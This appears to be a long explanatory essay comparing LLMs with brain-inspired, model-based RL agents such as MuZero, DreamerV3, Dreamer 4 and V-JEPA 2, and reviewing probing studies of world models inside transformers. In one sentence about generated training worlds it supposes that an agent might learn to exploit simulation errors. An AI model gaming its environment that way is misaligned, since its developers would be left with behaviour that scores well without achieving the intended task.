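Gwern attributes the gap in data between brains and LLMs to size. By a very loose estimate, the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights, about 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, and larger networks learn more from each example. He proposes training enormous networks on small, varied datasets at high learning rates. If this speculative explanation is right, the gap is weak evidence about whether AI needs RL or planning. The comparison also changes after pretraining, when LLMs can learn a good deal from a few examples, much as an educated adult can.

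It is much less clear that people use less computation. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay put a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which would have cost about $200,000 to run that year. Chinchilla, a leading LLM of 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, only about twice the estimate for a human lifetime.

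Byrnes's guess is far lower. He suggested that one consumer graphics card would be enough, which would mean training a human-level AI with a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. For Chinchilla, a thousandth is 6 × 10^20 operations, 1/500 of the reader's figure for a lifetime. Byrnes based the guess on his views about which computations the brain performs, and did not defend it in that essay.

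Another reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing each as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes. The objection assumes that an AI would need a separate number for every connection. Brains may be very redundant, since children can recover remarkably well after losing half of theirs. But Gwern notes in his essay that many findings in neuroscience suggest each connection is equivalent to thousands of weights, in which case the card would fall even further short. These estimates are too far apart to support a firm conclusion about the hardware a brain-like AI would need.

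### Evolution and upbringing as training

Defenders of LLMs can reply that evolution has already given a newborn a kind of training. It selected among brains for hundreds of millions of years, and an LLM's training, which starts from random weights, has to make up for all of that.

The size of the genome limits this reply. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a trained network of anything like that size. It could have passed on a learning algorithm, a set of drives and a rough wiring plan, which AI researchers design by hand. Evolution is thus more like the search for a good design than like pretraining. That supports Byrnes's view that a compact algorithm exists, but it may still be very hard to find.

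Upbringing is a better candidate for the missing training. A commenter argued that a brain is useless for science without 5 to 15 years of close attention from adults, and knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes replied that eager learners need little more than a library or the internet. He also cited Nicaraguan Sign Language, which was created by children who had not already learned a grammatical language. The commenter found the example interesting but thought human language as a whole probably took centuries or millennia to develop.

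Nicaraguan Sign Language is good evidence that children do more than imitate. But most of what any scientist knows came from other people. Populations of brains, not any single brain, built science from nothing over thousands of years, using speech and later writing to preserve what each generation learned. A fair comparison would give a population of AIs the same means of keeping and sharing results.

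### How much the cortex differs from an LLM

Some of Byrnes's readers accepted that the brain is the right guide but thought the evidence from it favored LLMs. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum), suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a huge predictive model of the world. On this view, LLMs mainly lack the parts beneath the cortex, which handle reward and the choice of actions, and transformative AI would be an LLM with some extra components. Another reader quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as writing that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

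Byrnes thinks that if researchers understood the cortex, they could build a simulation that learned to do everything the cortex does. There are dozens of theories of its six or so layers of cells, but they contradict one another, and simulations based on them can do very little. This shows that nobody has a complete theory, but the missing part could be small, because a theory that is mostly right could still produce a useless simulation.

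A more specific difference is how LLMs and people use their predictions. When an LLM learns in pretraining that a certain phrase follows a certain context, it starts to produce the phrase in that context. Byrnes points out that a person who hears a friend say something baffling may ask what the friend meant, but does not start repeating it. She can also predict what her friend would say without saying it herself. So the cortex could mainly make predictions and still be part of a system that chooses words for reasons other than how likely they are. RL after pretraining narrows this difference, because it rewards an LLM for what its words achieve.

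### Matching brain activity with language models

Researchers have also compared LLMs with brains directly. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a scanner while an LLM processes the same words. The researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the LLM's internal numbers, then test it on a part of the story they held back. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that LLMs predict activity in the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes later work that used LLMs to find sentences that drive or suppress activity in this network.

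What the match between LLMs and brain activity means is less clear. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and Song, 2024) found that in one widely used dataset, sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and fixed meanings for each word explained most of the match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and found a match in all three languages. But representations that took account of context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word meanings did, and the layers that predicted words best were not the ones that matched the brain best. Brains and LLMs may therefore represent words in similar ways without processing them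 similarly.

People also do most of their reasoning outside the language network. The network shows little activity when they work with numbers or think about what someone else believes, according to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025). Mathematics and unfamiliar problems engage a separate set of regions called the multiple-demand network. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that people who have lost much of their language through brain damage can still reason logically. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) reported that the language network corresponds more closely to an LLM's command of the formal rules of language than to its ability to use language for other purposes.

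The similarity between LLMs and the brain may extend beyond the brain's language system. LLMs also solve problems that people solve with other regions, and there is some sign of a match there too. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) had 25 people and eight LLMs complete sequences with hidden patterns, such as ABCDDCBA. Pairs of patterns that the LLMs represented similarly tended to produce similar electrical activity at the front of the scalp, with an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.02 for recordings made while people rested before each problem. The study compared just eight patterns, and scalp electrodes locate activity poorly, so it cannot show that LLMs and the multiple-demand network work alike. Pinier and colleagues do not claim that people and LLMs reason by the same mechanism.

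### What an existence proof can establish

The brain proves that some physical system can do what transformative AI would have to do, but not that other kinds of system cannot. Birds showed that heavy bodies could fly, and engineers then built aircraft that fly differently, with fixed wings and engines. *Language and Thought* (2025) similarly argues that although LLMs show that strong powers of inference can come from language alone, they do not show that people acquire theirs that way.

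The brain is hard to use even as proof that a design suffices, because people have RL, planning, lifelong learning, bodies, social drives and a culture to learn from all at once. Dopamine recordings and the two-step task show that RL and planning are present, but they don't show which of these six features made science possible. Rats and monkeys also learn from reward, but they don't do science.

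The proof also doesn't show how soon researchers will find the brain's algorithm. One reader pointed out that neuroscience is an old field that has not found it, and saw no strong reason to expect it within 5 or 10 years if LLMs fall short. Another answered that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, but did not think cheap computation alone justified a probability above about 25% of finding the algorithm within ten years.

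The brain is therefore good evidence that AI progress could continue by another route if LLMs stalled. The claim that LLMs will stall needs a separate argument based on facts about LLMs, such as Byrnes's argument about what a model with fixed weights can learn.

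## What model-based reinforcement learning systems have achieved

Engineers have built many agents that learn and use a world model, and their results are more direct evidence about the approach than the brain is. Most of the successes are in games, where a program can play millions of rounds and the score supplies the reward. By the end of 2023, such agents had played Go far better than any human, learned some Atari games in two hours and found diamonds in Minecraft. Later work has extended the approach to recorded video and robot arms.

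### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, did not have to learn the model it plans with, because its programmers gave it the rules. As it searches through possible continuations, it uses the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. It learned everything else by playing against itself. Few problems outside board games come with exact rules.

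MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

s[0] = h(observations so far)

r[k], s[k] = g(s[k−1], a[k])

p[k], v[k] = f(s[k])

The representation function h turns recent board positions or screen images into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and estimates how promising each action is (p) and how much reward will follow (v).

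MuZero's hidden state only has to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it can leave out everything else and need not resemble a board. MuZero uses rewards and the results of its own searches to learn what to keep. LeCun's JEPA also leaves out detail, but it learns what to keep from the video itself.

Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations inside this model. Each one starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score at every step:

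score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n) × [1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652)]

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability that f gave the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position. The term in brackets stays between 1.25 and 1.29 for up to 800 simulations.

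Suppose a position has two possible moves and 100 simulations have passed through it. Move A has P = 0.7, 80 visits and an average value of 0.55. Move B has P = 0.3, 20 visits and an average of 0.50. Their scores are about

A: 0.55 + 0.7 × 10 / 81 × 1.255 = 0.66

B: 0.50 + 0.3 × 10 / 21 × 1.255 = 0.68

The next simulation therefore tries B, which has a slightly lower average but has been visited less often. If B's average stays at 0.50, A overtakes it again after three more visits to B.

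When a simulation reaches a move that no earlier one has tried, g predicts the result and f estimates its value. MuZero then includes that value, plus any rewards along the way, in the average for each move that led there. After the last simulation, it chooses a move based on how many simulations tried each one.

The search results also train the network. If the search gave A 80% of the visits and B 20%, training moves f's probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 toward 0.8 and 0.2. MuZero replays stretches of its past games through g, five steps at a time, and reduces the total

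loss = sum over the steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

Training moves the predicted reward toward the reward actually received. It moves the predicted value toward the final result in board games, and in Atari toward the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The network thus learns to predict immediately what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find, and the next search starts from better predictions. LeCun's plan to train a fast policy on the results of slow planning uses the same idea.

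MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Researchers also tested it on 57 Atari video games, where a score of 0% means random play and 100% means the level of a human tester. Its median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, which it beat in 42 of the games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each game, or about ten and a half years of play by the conversion in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). A version designed to use less data reached 731% with 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, while the best model-free agent trained on the same number of frames reached 431%.

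Extra search during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero had trained with a tenth of a second of search per move, and it kept getting stronger as search time increased to ten seconds. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and the trained network played well even without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. Search during training did help, at least in Ms. Pac-Man, where a model-free version of the same system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

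### Learning from two hours of play

AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five a day 11,500 years, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Their own model-based agent, EfficientZero, trained on two hours of play for each of 26 Atari games. Its mean score was 194% of the human level and its median was 109%. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, and a few very high scores pulled up the mean. DQN, a well-known model-free agent, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

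EfficientZero is MuZero with three changes, the most important of which is in how it learns the world model. MuZero learns its model from a few numbers per step, which is too little information when data is scarce. EfficientZero also compares its predicted hidden state with the one it computes from the next frame, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. This is close to LeCun's argument that an agent learns more from prediction than from reward.

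The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps, which is easier than predicting the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, a player who doesn't move will clearly lose the point soon, but it is hard to say on exactly which frame. The third change uses the model to revise value estimates from old games, which the agent played when it was weaker.

The world model may not account for all of this efficiency. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully tuned model-free agent did about as well as a model-based one on the same small budget. Another model-free agent, SPR, had already used a prediction task much like EfficientZero's, without planning. But SPR and the other model-free agents of the time scored well below EfficientZero.

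### Practising inside predictions

MuZero uses its model to compare moves before it acts, whereas DreamerV3 uses its model for practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes how the agent stores what it has seen and starts short imagined runs from those moments. Its actor and critic learn from these runs. When DreamerV3 plays for real, it takes the actions its actor chooses and does not look ahead.

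With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, a standard model-free method, in all eight groups of tasks, which included more than 150 tasks ranging from Atari games to simulated robots. On Atari, it also outscored MuZero at 200 million frames with a fraction of the computing power. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. When the researchers switched off different sources of learning, they found that performance depended mostly on training the world model to reconstruct its inputs, and much less on training it to predict rewards.

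The hardest test was finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. A player has to gather wood, mine stone and iron, make better tools along the way, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Earlier agents had needed recordings of human play or a sequence of training tasks designed for the game. DreamerV3 started with no knowledge of Minecraft and found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs. Three model-free agents, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, found none with the same amount of training.

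However, even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the agent's memory may be too short for such long tasks.

The agent also looked ahead much less than the result might suggest. It practised on imagined runs of 16 steps, which is less than a second of Minecraft because the game advances 20 steps a second. The critic estimated everything after that, but it discounted the future so steeply that a reward 17 seconds away counted for 37% of an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counted for almost nothing. The agent could make progress because the researchers rewarded it for 12 milestones along the way, from the first log to the diamond.

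### DreamerV3 and Voyager

An LLM reached diamonds in Minecraft the same year. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays the game by writing programs, without any change to its weights. It proposes a task suited to the player's inventory and location, then writes code to carry it out. GPT-4 revises the code using error messages and feedback from the game, such as that the player needs two more planks. If another copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete, Voyager saves the program in a library and can reuse it in later programs.

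The two agents had such different equipment that their results are not a ranking:

| | DreamerV3 | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | None | What GPT-4 had learned from its training text |
| Input | A 64 × 64 pixel image, the inventory, health and hunger | Text giving the inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, position and health |
| Actions | Basic movements, plus crafting in a single step | Programs that call ready-made functions, such as finding and mining a block |
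| Goals | Rewards for 12 milestones that people chose | Tasks that GPT-4 chose and judged |
| After death | The game ends | The player returns with all its possessions |
| Experience | 100 million steps per run | At most 160 rounds of prompting per run |
| Result | A diamond in all ten runs, but in only 0.4% of games | Diamond tools in one run out of three |

DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps in Minecraft, which is 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps a second, though the researchers put it at about 100 days. They made blocks break faster, because an agent that explores at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned from human play and then from reinforcement learning, had used 720 graphics processors for nine days to get diamonds.

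Voyager relied on Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft, to perceive the game and control its movements. Hafner and colleagues point this out, and Wang and colleagues, who built Voyager, declined to compare it with agents that play from the screen. DreamerV3 had to learn by trial and error that wood can be made into planks and planks into tools, whereas Voyager's language model, GPT-4, could have learned this from its training text.

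Voyager was much better at deciding what to do next. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random order, the number of different items it found fell by 93%. It could also use its skills in a new world, where it started with an empty inventory and made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts. Some of its mistakes were typical of LLMs at the time. GPT-4 proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and tried to use cobblestone as fuel.

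In 2023, an LLM agent like Voyager could direct a long project in a world that people had written about, if other software handled sight and movement. A model-based agent like DreamerV3 could learn to see, move and make tools from scratch, but it needed an enormous amount of practice and rarely completed the task. Much office work is closer to Voyager's situation because it already runs on text and code, while a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to handle sight and movement itself, as DreamerV3 did.

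### Learning from recordings

DreamerV3 could fail at Minecraft for weeks without doing any damage, but a robot that learned this way would break things. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself. A transformer first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, the agent improved through RL inside its own predictions. These stages resemble the training of a modern LLM, with video in place of text.

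The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in seven games (0.7%). Another agent, built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, learned to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games and found no diamonds. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of pretraining, and the world model did better. But Gemma 3 is small, and the test used it only to copy actions, without the reasoning and programming that made Voyager work.

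People also tested the models by attempting 16 tasks inside the predicted game, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They succeeded at 14 in Dreamer 4's model and at five in the best earlier one, which tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed on their own.

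The model also needed little data on key presses to learn their effects. Training with key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings worked nearly as well as training with them for all 2,541. In another test, the model saw key presses only from the game's ordinary landscape, plus video without key presses from two other regions that look very different. In those two regions, it gained about three quarters as much accuracy as it would have with key presses from every region. This shows that the model could transfer what it learned about actions from one region to another, though all the regions were in the same game.

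### Robots and generated worlds

V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's former group at Meta, is the closest thing so far to a test of his design. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the part that summarises images and used 62 hours of video from a robot arm to train a predictor of how the arm's movements change the summary. They used no reward at any stage.

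The robot receives a picture of the goal, tries 800 possible movements in its model and measures how far each predicted summary is from the summary of the goal picture. It then samples new movements near the best ones. After ten rounds it carries out the resulting movement, looks again and repeats the process. This is the model-predictive control that LeCun recommends. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with 20 trials of each task. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations.

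| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot planned only one movement ahead, which took 16 seconds each time. A model that generated full video needed four minutes per movement and did worse, which supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries. For tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, however, people gave the robot two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

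Assran and colleagues say longer plans are difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length and because prediction errors accumulate. LeCun objects to LLMs on the grounds that their errors accumulate, but his alternative has the same problem. A robot can limit these errors by observing the world again after every movement, just as an LLM agent can run its code and read the error message, but neither method helps when a plan has to be right before the first step.

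Other developers are trying to generate environments where agents can practise. Google's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a realistic scene that an agent can move around in. If this worked well, developers could train agents for situations that no one has built a simulator for. So far, according to Transformer, the scenes last a few minutes and agents can do little in them beyond walking and jumping. Hafner and colleagues could not include Genie 3 in their Minecraft comparison because it accepts only camera movements and a single all-purpose "interact" button. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says that these models show "what a viewer would see, not what is." An agent trained in such a world might learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

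Some researchers now try to reduce the errors by predicting less. *Embodied Graph* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that represents a scene as a short list of objects and the relations between them. Every 50 steps it picks an object to approach or act on, and a copy of DreamerV3 carries out the movements. It was the only one of five agents to find diamonds in Minecraft within five million steps, a twentieth of the number DreamerV3 was originally allowed. But all five started with the tools they needed, so they could skip most of the 12 milestones.

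Wu and colleagues also used their model to help an LLM operate websites. The LLM proposes several clicks or entries, the world model predicts what each would do to the page, and a second language model picks one. Here the world model is an added component, as in category C of Byrnes's table.

### Where the goals and the practice came from

These systems work best when they have a clear reward and can easily practise many times. MuZero could plan without being given the rules of Go, but it still needed a program that could run millions of games and determine who had won. Most work has neither a clear reward nor an easy way to practise. For example, someone who starts a company gets one attempt every few years, and it may take just as long to find out whether a decision was good.

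People also did much of the planning in the longer tasks. They supplied DreamerV3's 12 milestones, the robot's intermediate pictures, and Dreamer 4's fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond. Byrnes said in 2023 that AI researchers had failed to automate breaking large goals into smaller ones, and LeCun's configurator would have to learn to do this. Of the Minecraft agents, only Voyager set its own subgoals, and it used an LLM, GPT-4, to do so. This is some evidence against the view that LLMs lack "this planning piece", although GPT-4 may have been recalling advice about a popular game.

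There is even less evidence that skill carries over from one field to another. DreamerV3 used the same settings for all its tasks but trained a separate agent from scratch for each one. Its developers named a single world model for many fields as a goal for future work. Chess skill would not make such an agent any better at folding proteins, as Transformer notes, though the same learning method might work for both. Waymo's driverless cars, which also learn from real and simulated experience, have driven more than 200 million miles on the road and billions in simulation, and they drive well but can do nothing else. By contrast, an LLM that writes a contract can also debug a program, because its training text covered both.

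A general model-based agent may still be possible. None of these projects was an attempt to build one, though V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3 took some early steps. The results are good evidence that world models make learning faster and that planning can take a system beyond human skill, but they give little support to the stronger claim that such systems will do open-ended work that LLMs cannot.

### The argument from investment

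Advocates reply that the comparison is unfair, because LLMs have had far more money and data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, similar to Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion, and the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, which has about 1 billion. GPT-2's text soon became incoherent. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was far more useful.

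Larger versions of Dreamer learned better from less experience, which is some reason to expect gains from scale. Investors have also started to provide the money. World Labs raised $1 billion in 2026 and Odyssey $310 million, and LeCun's and Silver's companies have raised similar sums.

For developers of world models, data may be harder to get than money. LLM developers could start with text already on the internet, whereas world models ideally need first-person video of ordinary tasks. Some start-ups pay people to wear a camera on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Dreamer 4's results are encouraging because they suggest that only a small part of the video needs a record of the actions.

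The claim that this research has been neglected is also only partly true. Before the transformer, RL agents were DeepMind's main line of research, with some of the best researchers and computers in the field. That effort produced AlphaZero and MuZero, but no general assistant. World models trained on internet video are much newer, and the argument from investment is stronger for them.

If Cameron's comparison with GPT-2 is right, world models in 2026 are about seven years behind LLMs, since GPT-2 came out in 2019. They might advance faster than LLMs did, because developers can reuse the same chips, transformers and training methods. But a gap of that size is evidence against the version of the sceptical claim in which another design reaches transformative AI first.

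## Whether language models contain models of the world

The agents MuZero and DreamerV3 each have a separate part for predicting their surroundings. An LLM has no such part, but Sutskever claimed in 2023 that training a network to predict text gives it a world model anyway. Researchers have tested this claim by examining networks' internals and by looking for mistakes that a good world model would prevent.

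Researchers use "world model" in two senses. In model-based RL, it means a predictor of what happens next, especially after an action. *World Models* (2018), for example, paired such a predictor with a small controller that used it to act. In much of the research on language models, it means something less demanding, an internal record of the current situation, such as the position of the pieces in a game. Most of the evidence from before 2024 concerns such records.

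### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may flip several times after a player places it, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on a given square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no information about the board or the rules. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games, since a version that never saw one of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

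To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a much smaller network that predicts each square's state from the main network's activations, the numbers computed between its input and its output. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Probes of an untrained Othello-GPT were wrong about roughly 26% of them, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

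A network might hold information without using it, so the researchers also edited the internal board. Partway through the calculation, they changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, and then let the network finish. If the network used the board, it should predict the moves that were legal on the altered one. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68 mistakes on the altered board. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the training data.

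The internal board turned out to have a simple form. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had misclassified more than 20% of squares when trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and their linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also flip a disc on the internal board by simply adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

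From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it did not rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

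### Maps and dates

Othello-GPT is a language model only in a loose sense, because its vocabulary consists only of Othello moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, an LLM trained on ordinary text. They gave it the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from its activations. On names withheld from training, the probe for the largest Llama 2 model explained 91% of the variation in position across the world, but only 36% within New York City. Another probe explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

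A probe might be able to predict where places are even if the LLM has no map. If the LLM recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn to put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Its error more than doubled but stayed well below chance level.

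Two papers attribute much of this result to simple patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that map-like representations can arise just because the names of nearby places tend to occur together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the probing on static embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near. These gave much of the same accuracy as LLMs. The LLMs were better mostly at choosing the right country or century, and less at ordering places or people within them.

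An LLM clearly holds a lot of geographical information, but this is weaker evidence for a world model than the Othello board-editing experiment. Gurnee and Tegmark also wrote that their findings did not amount to "a dynamic causal world model".

### Correct turns on an impossible map

Researchers had often judged a network's world model by how many of its predicted moves were legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this measure can be misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random doesn't track the board at all, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are almost never full.

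Their own test relies on the fact that a driver at a given street corner has the same choices whichever route led there. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using either the shortest routes between two points or random walks. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the shortest-route network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes that ended at the same corner. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

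They then added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network's training data included no drivers who left the best route, so learning the rest of the map would have done little to improve its predictions. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is a concern for LLMs because people mostly write about sensible actions and seldom about what would have happened after strange ones.

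Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency.

### A good map with a lost driver

A network that gives bad directions may still contain an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They could reliably read the taxi's position for 99.6% of intersections. When they inserted the internal code for one intersection and then gave the network a move, the code for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets. The network had therefore learned where the taxi was and, for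 most streets, where a move would take it.

The model made mistakes largely because it lost track of the current intersection. Test trips typically started 32 moves from their destination, compared with nine in training. When a trip had already been long and the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection sometimes became so weak that the signal for another intersection overrode it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

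This answers part of the earlier criticism, because the map drawn from the random-walk network's directions was much worse than the map inside the network. But the shortest-route network did lack a good map, with only 13% of its intersections reliably readable. Even an accurate internal map would also be of little use to a passenger if the network kept losing track of its position.

A change in training also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, this added training raised the share of moves for which a probe could read out the correct next intersection from 82% to 95%. LeCun also recommends predicting summaries, but here the method improved an ordinary token predictor instead of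 replacing it.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

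Researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it briefly to predict forces, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

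The test is harsh in that a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so tracking that mass would have done little to improve the network's predictions in training. But three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions. It seems to have learned different rules of thumb for different cases. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where networks they retrained to report the board often got it wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

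Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, did recover the law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to their experiment, also stresses inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a network toward some explanations rather than others. These results support building some structure into a network, at least for discovering laws from raw observations. LLMs have an advantage when the law is already known, because their training data includes physics textbooks. The experiment is more relevant to whether a network trained to predict data would find a law that nobody has written down.

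### A small JEPA against a large language model

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) offers new evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about the world. Balestriero and LeCun used 1,024 captioned images to compare text models with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. For each image, they found the ten others that DINOv2 represented most similarly, and for each caption, the ten others that the text model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 for random lists.

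| Text model | Weights | Alignment with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token model trained on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

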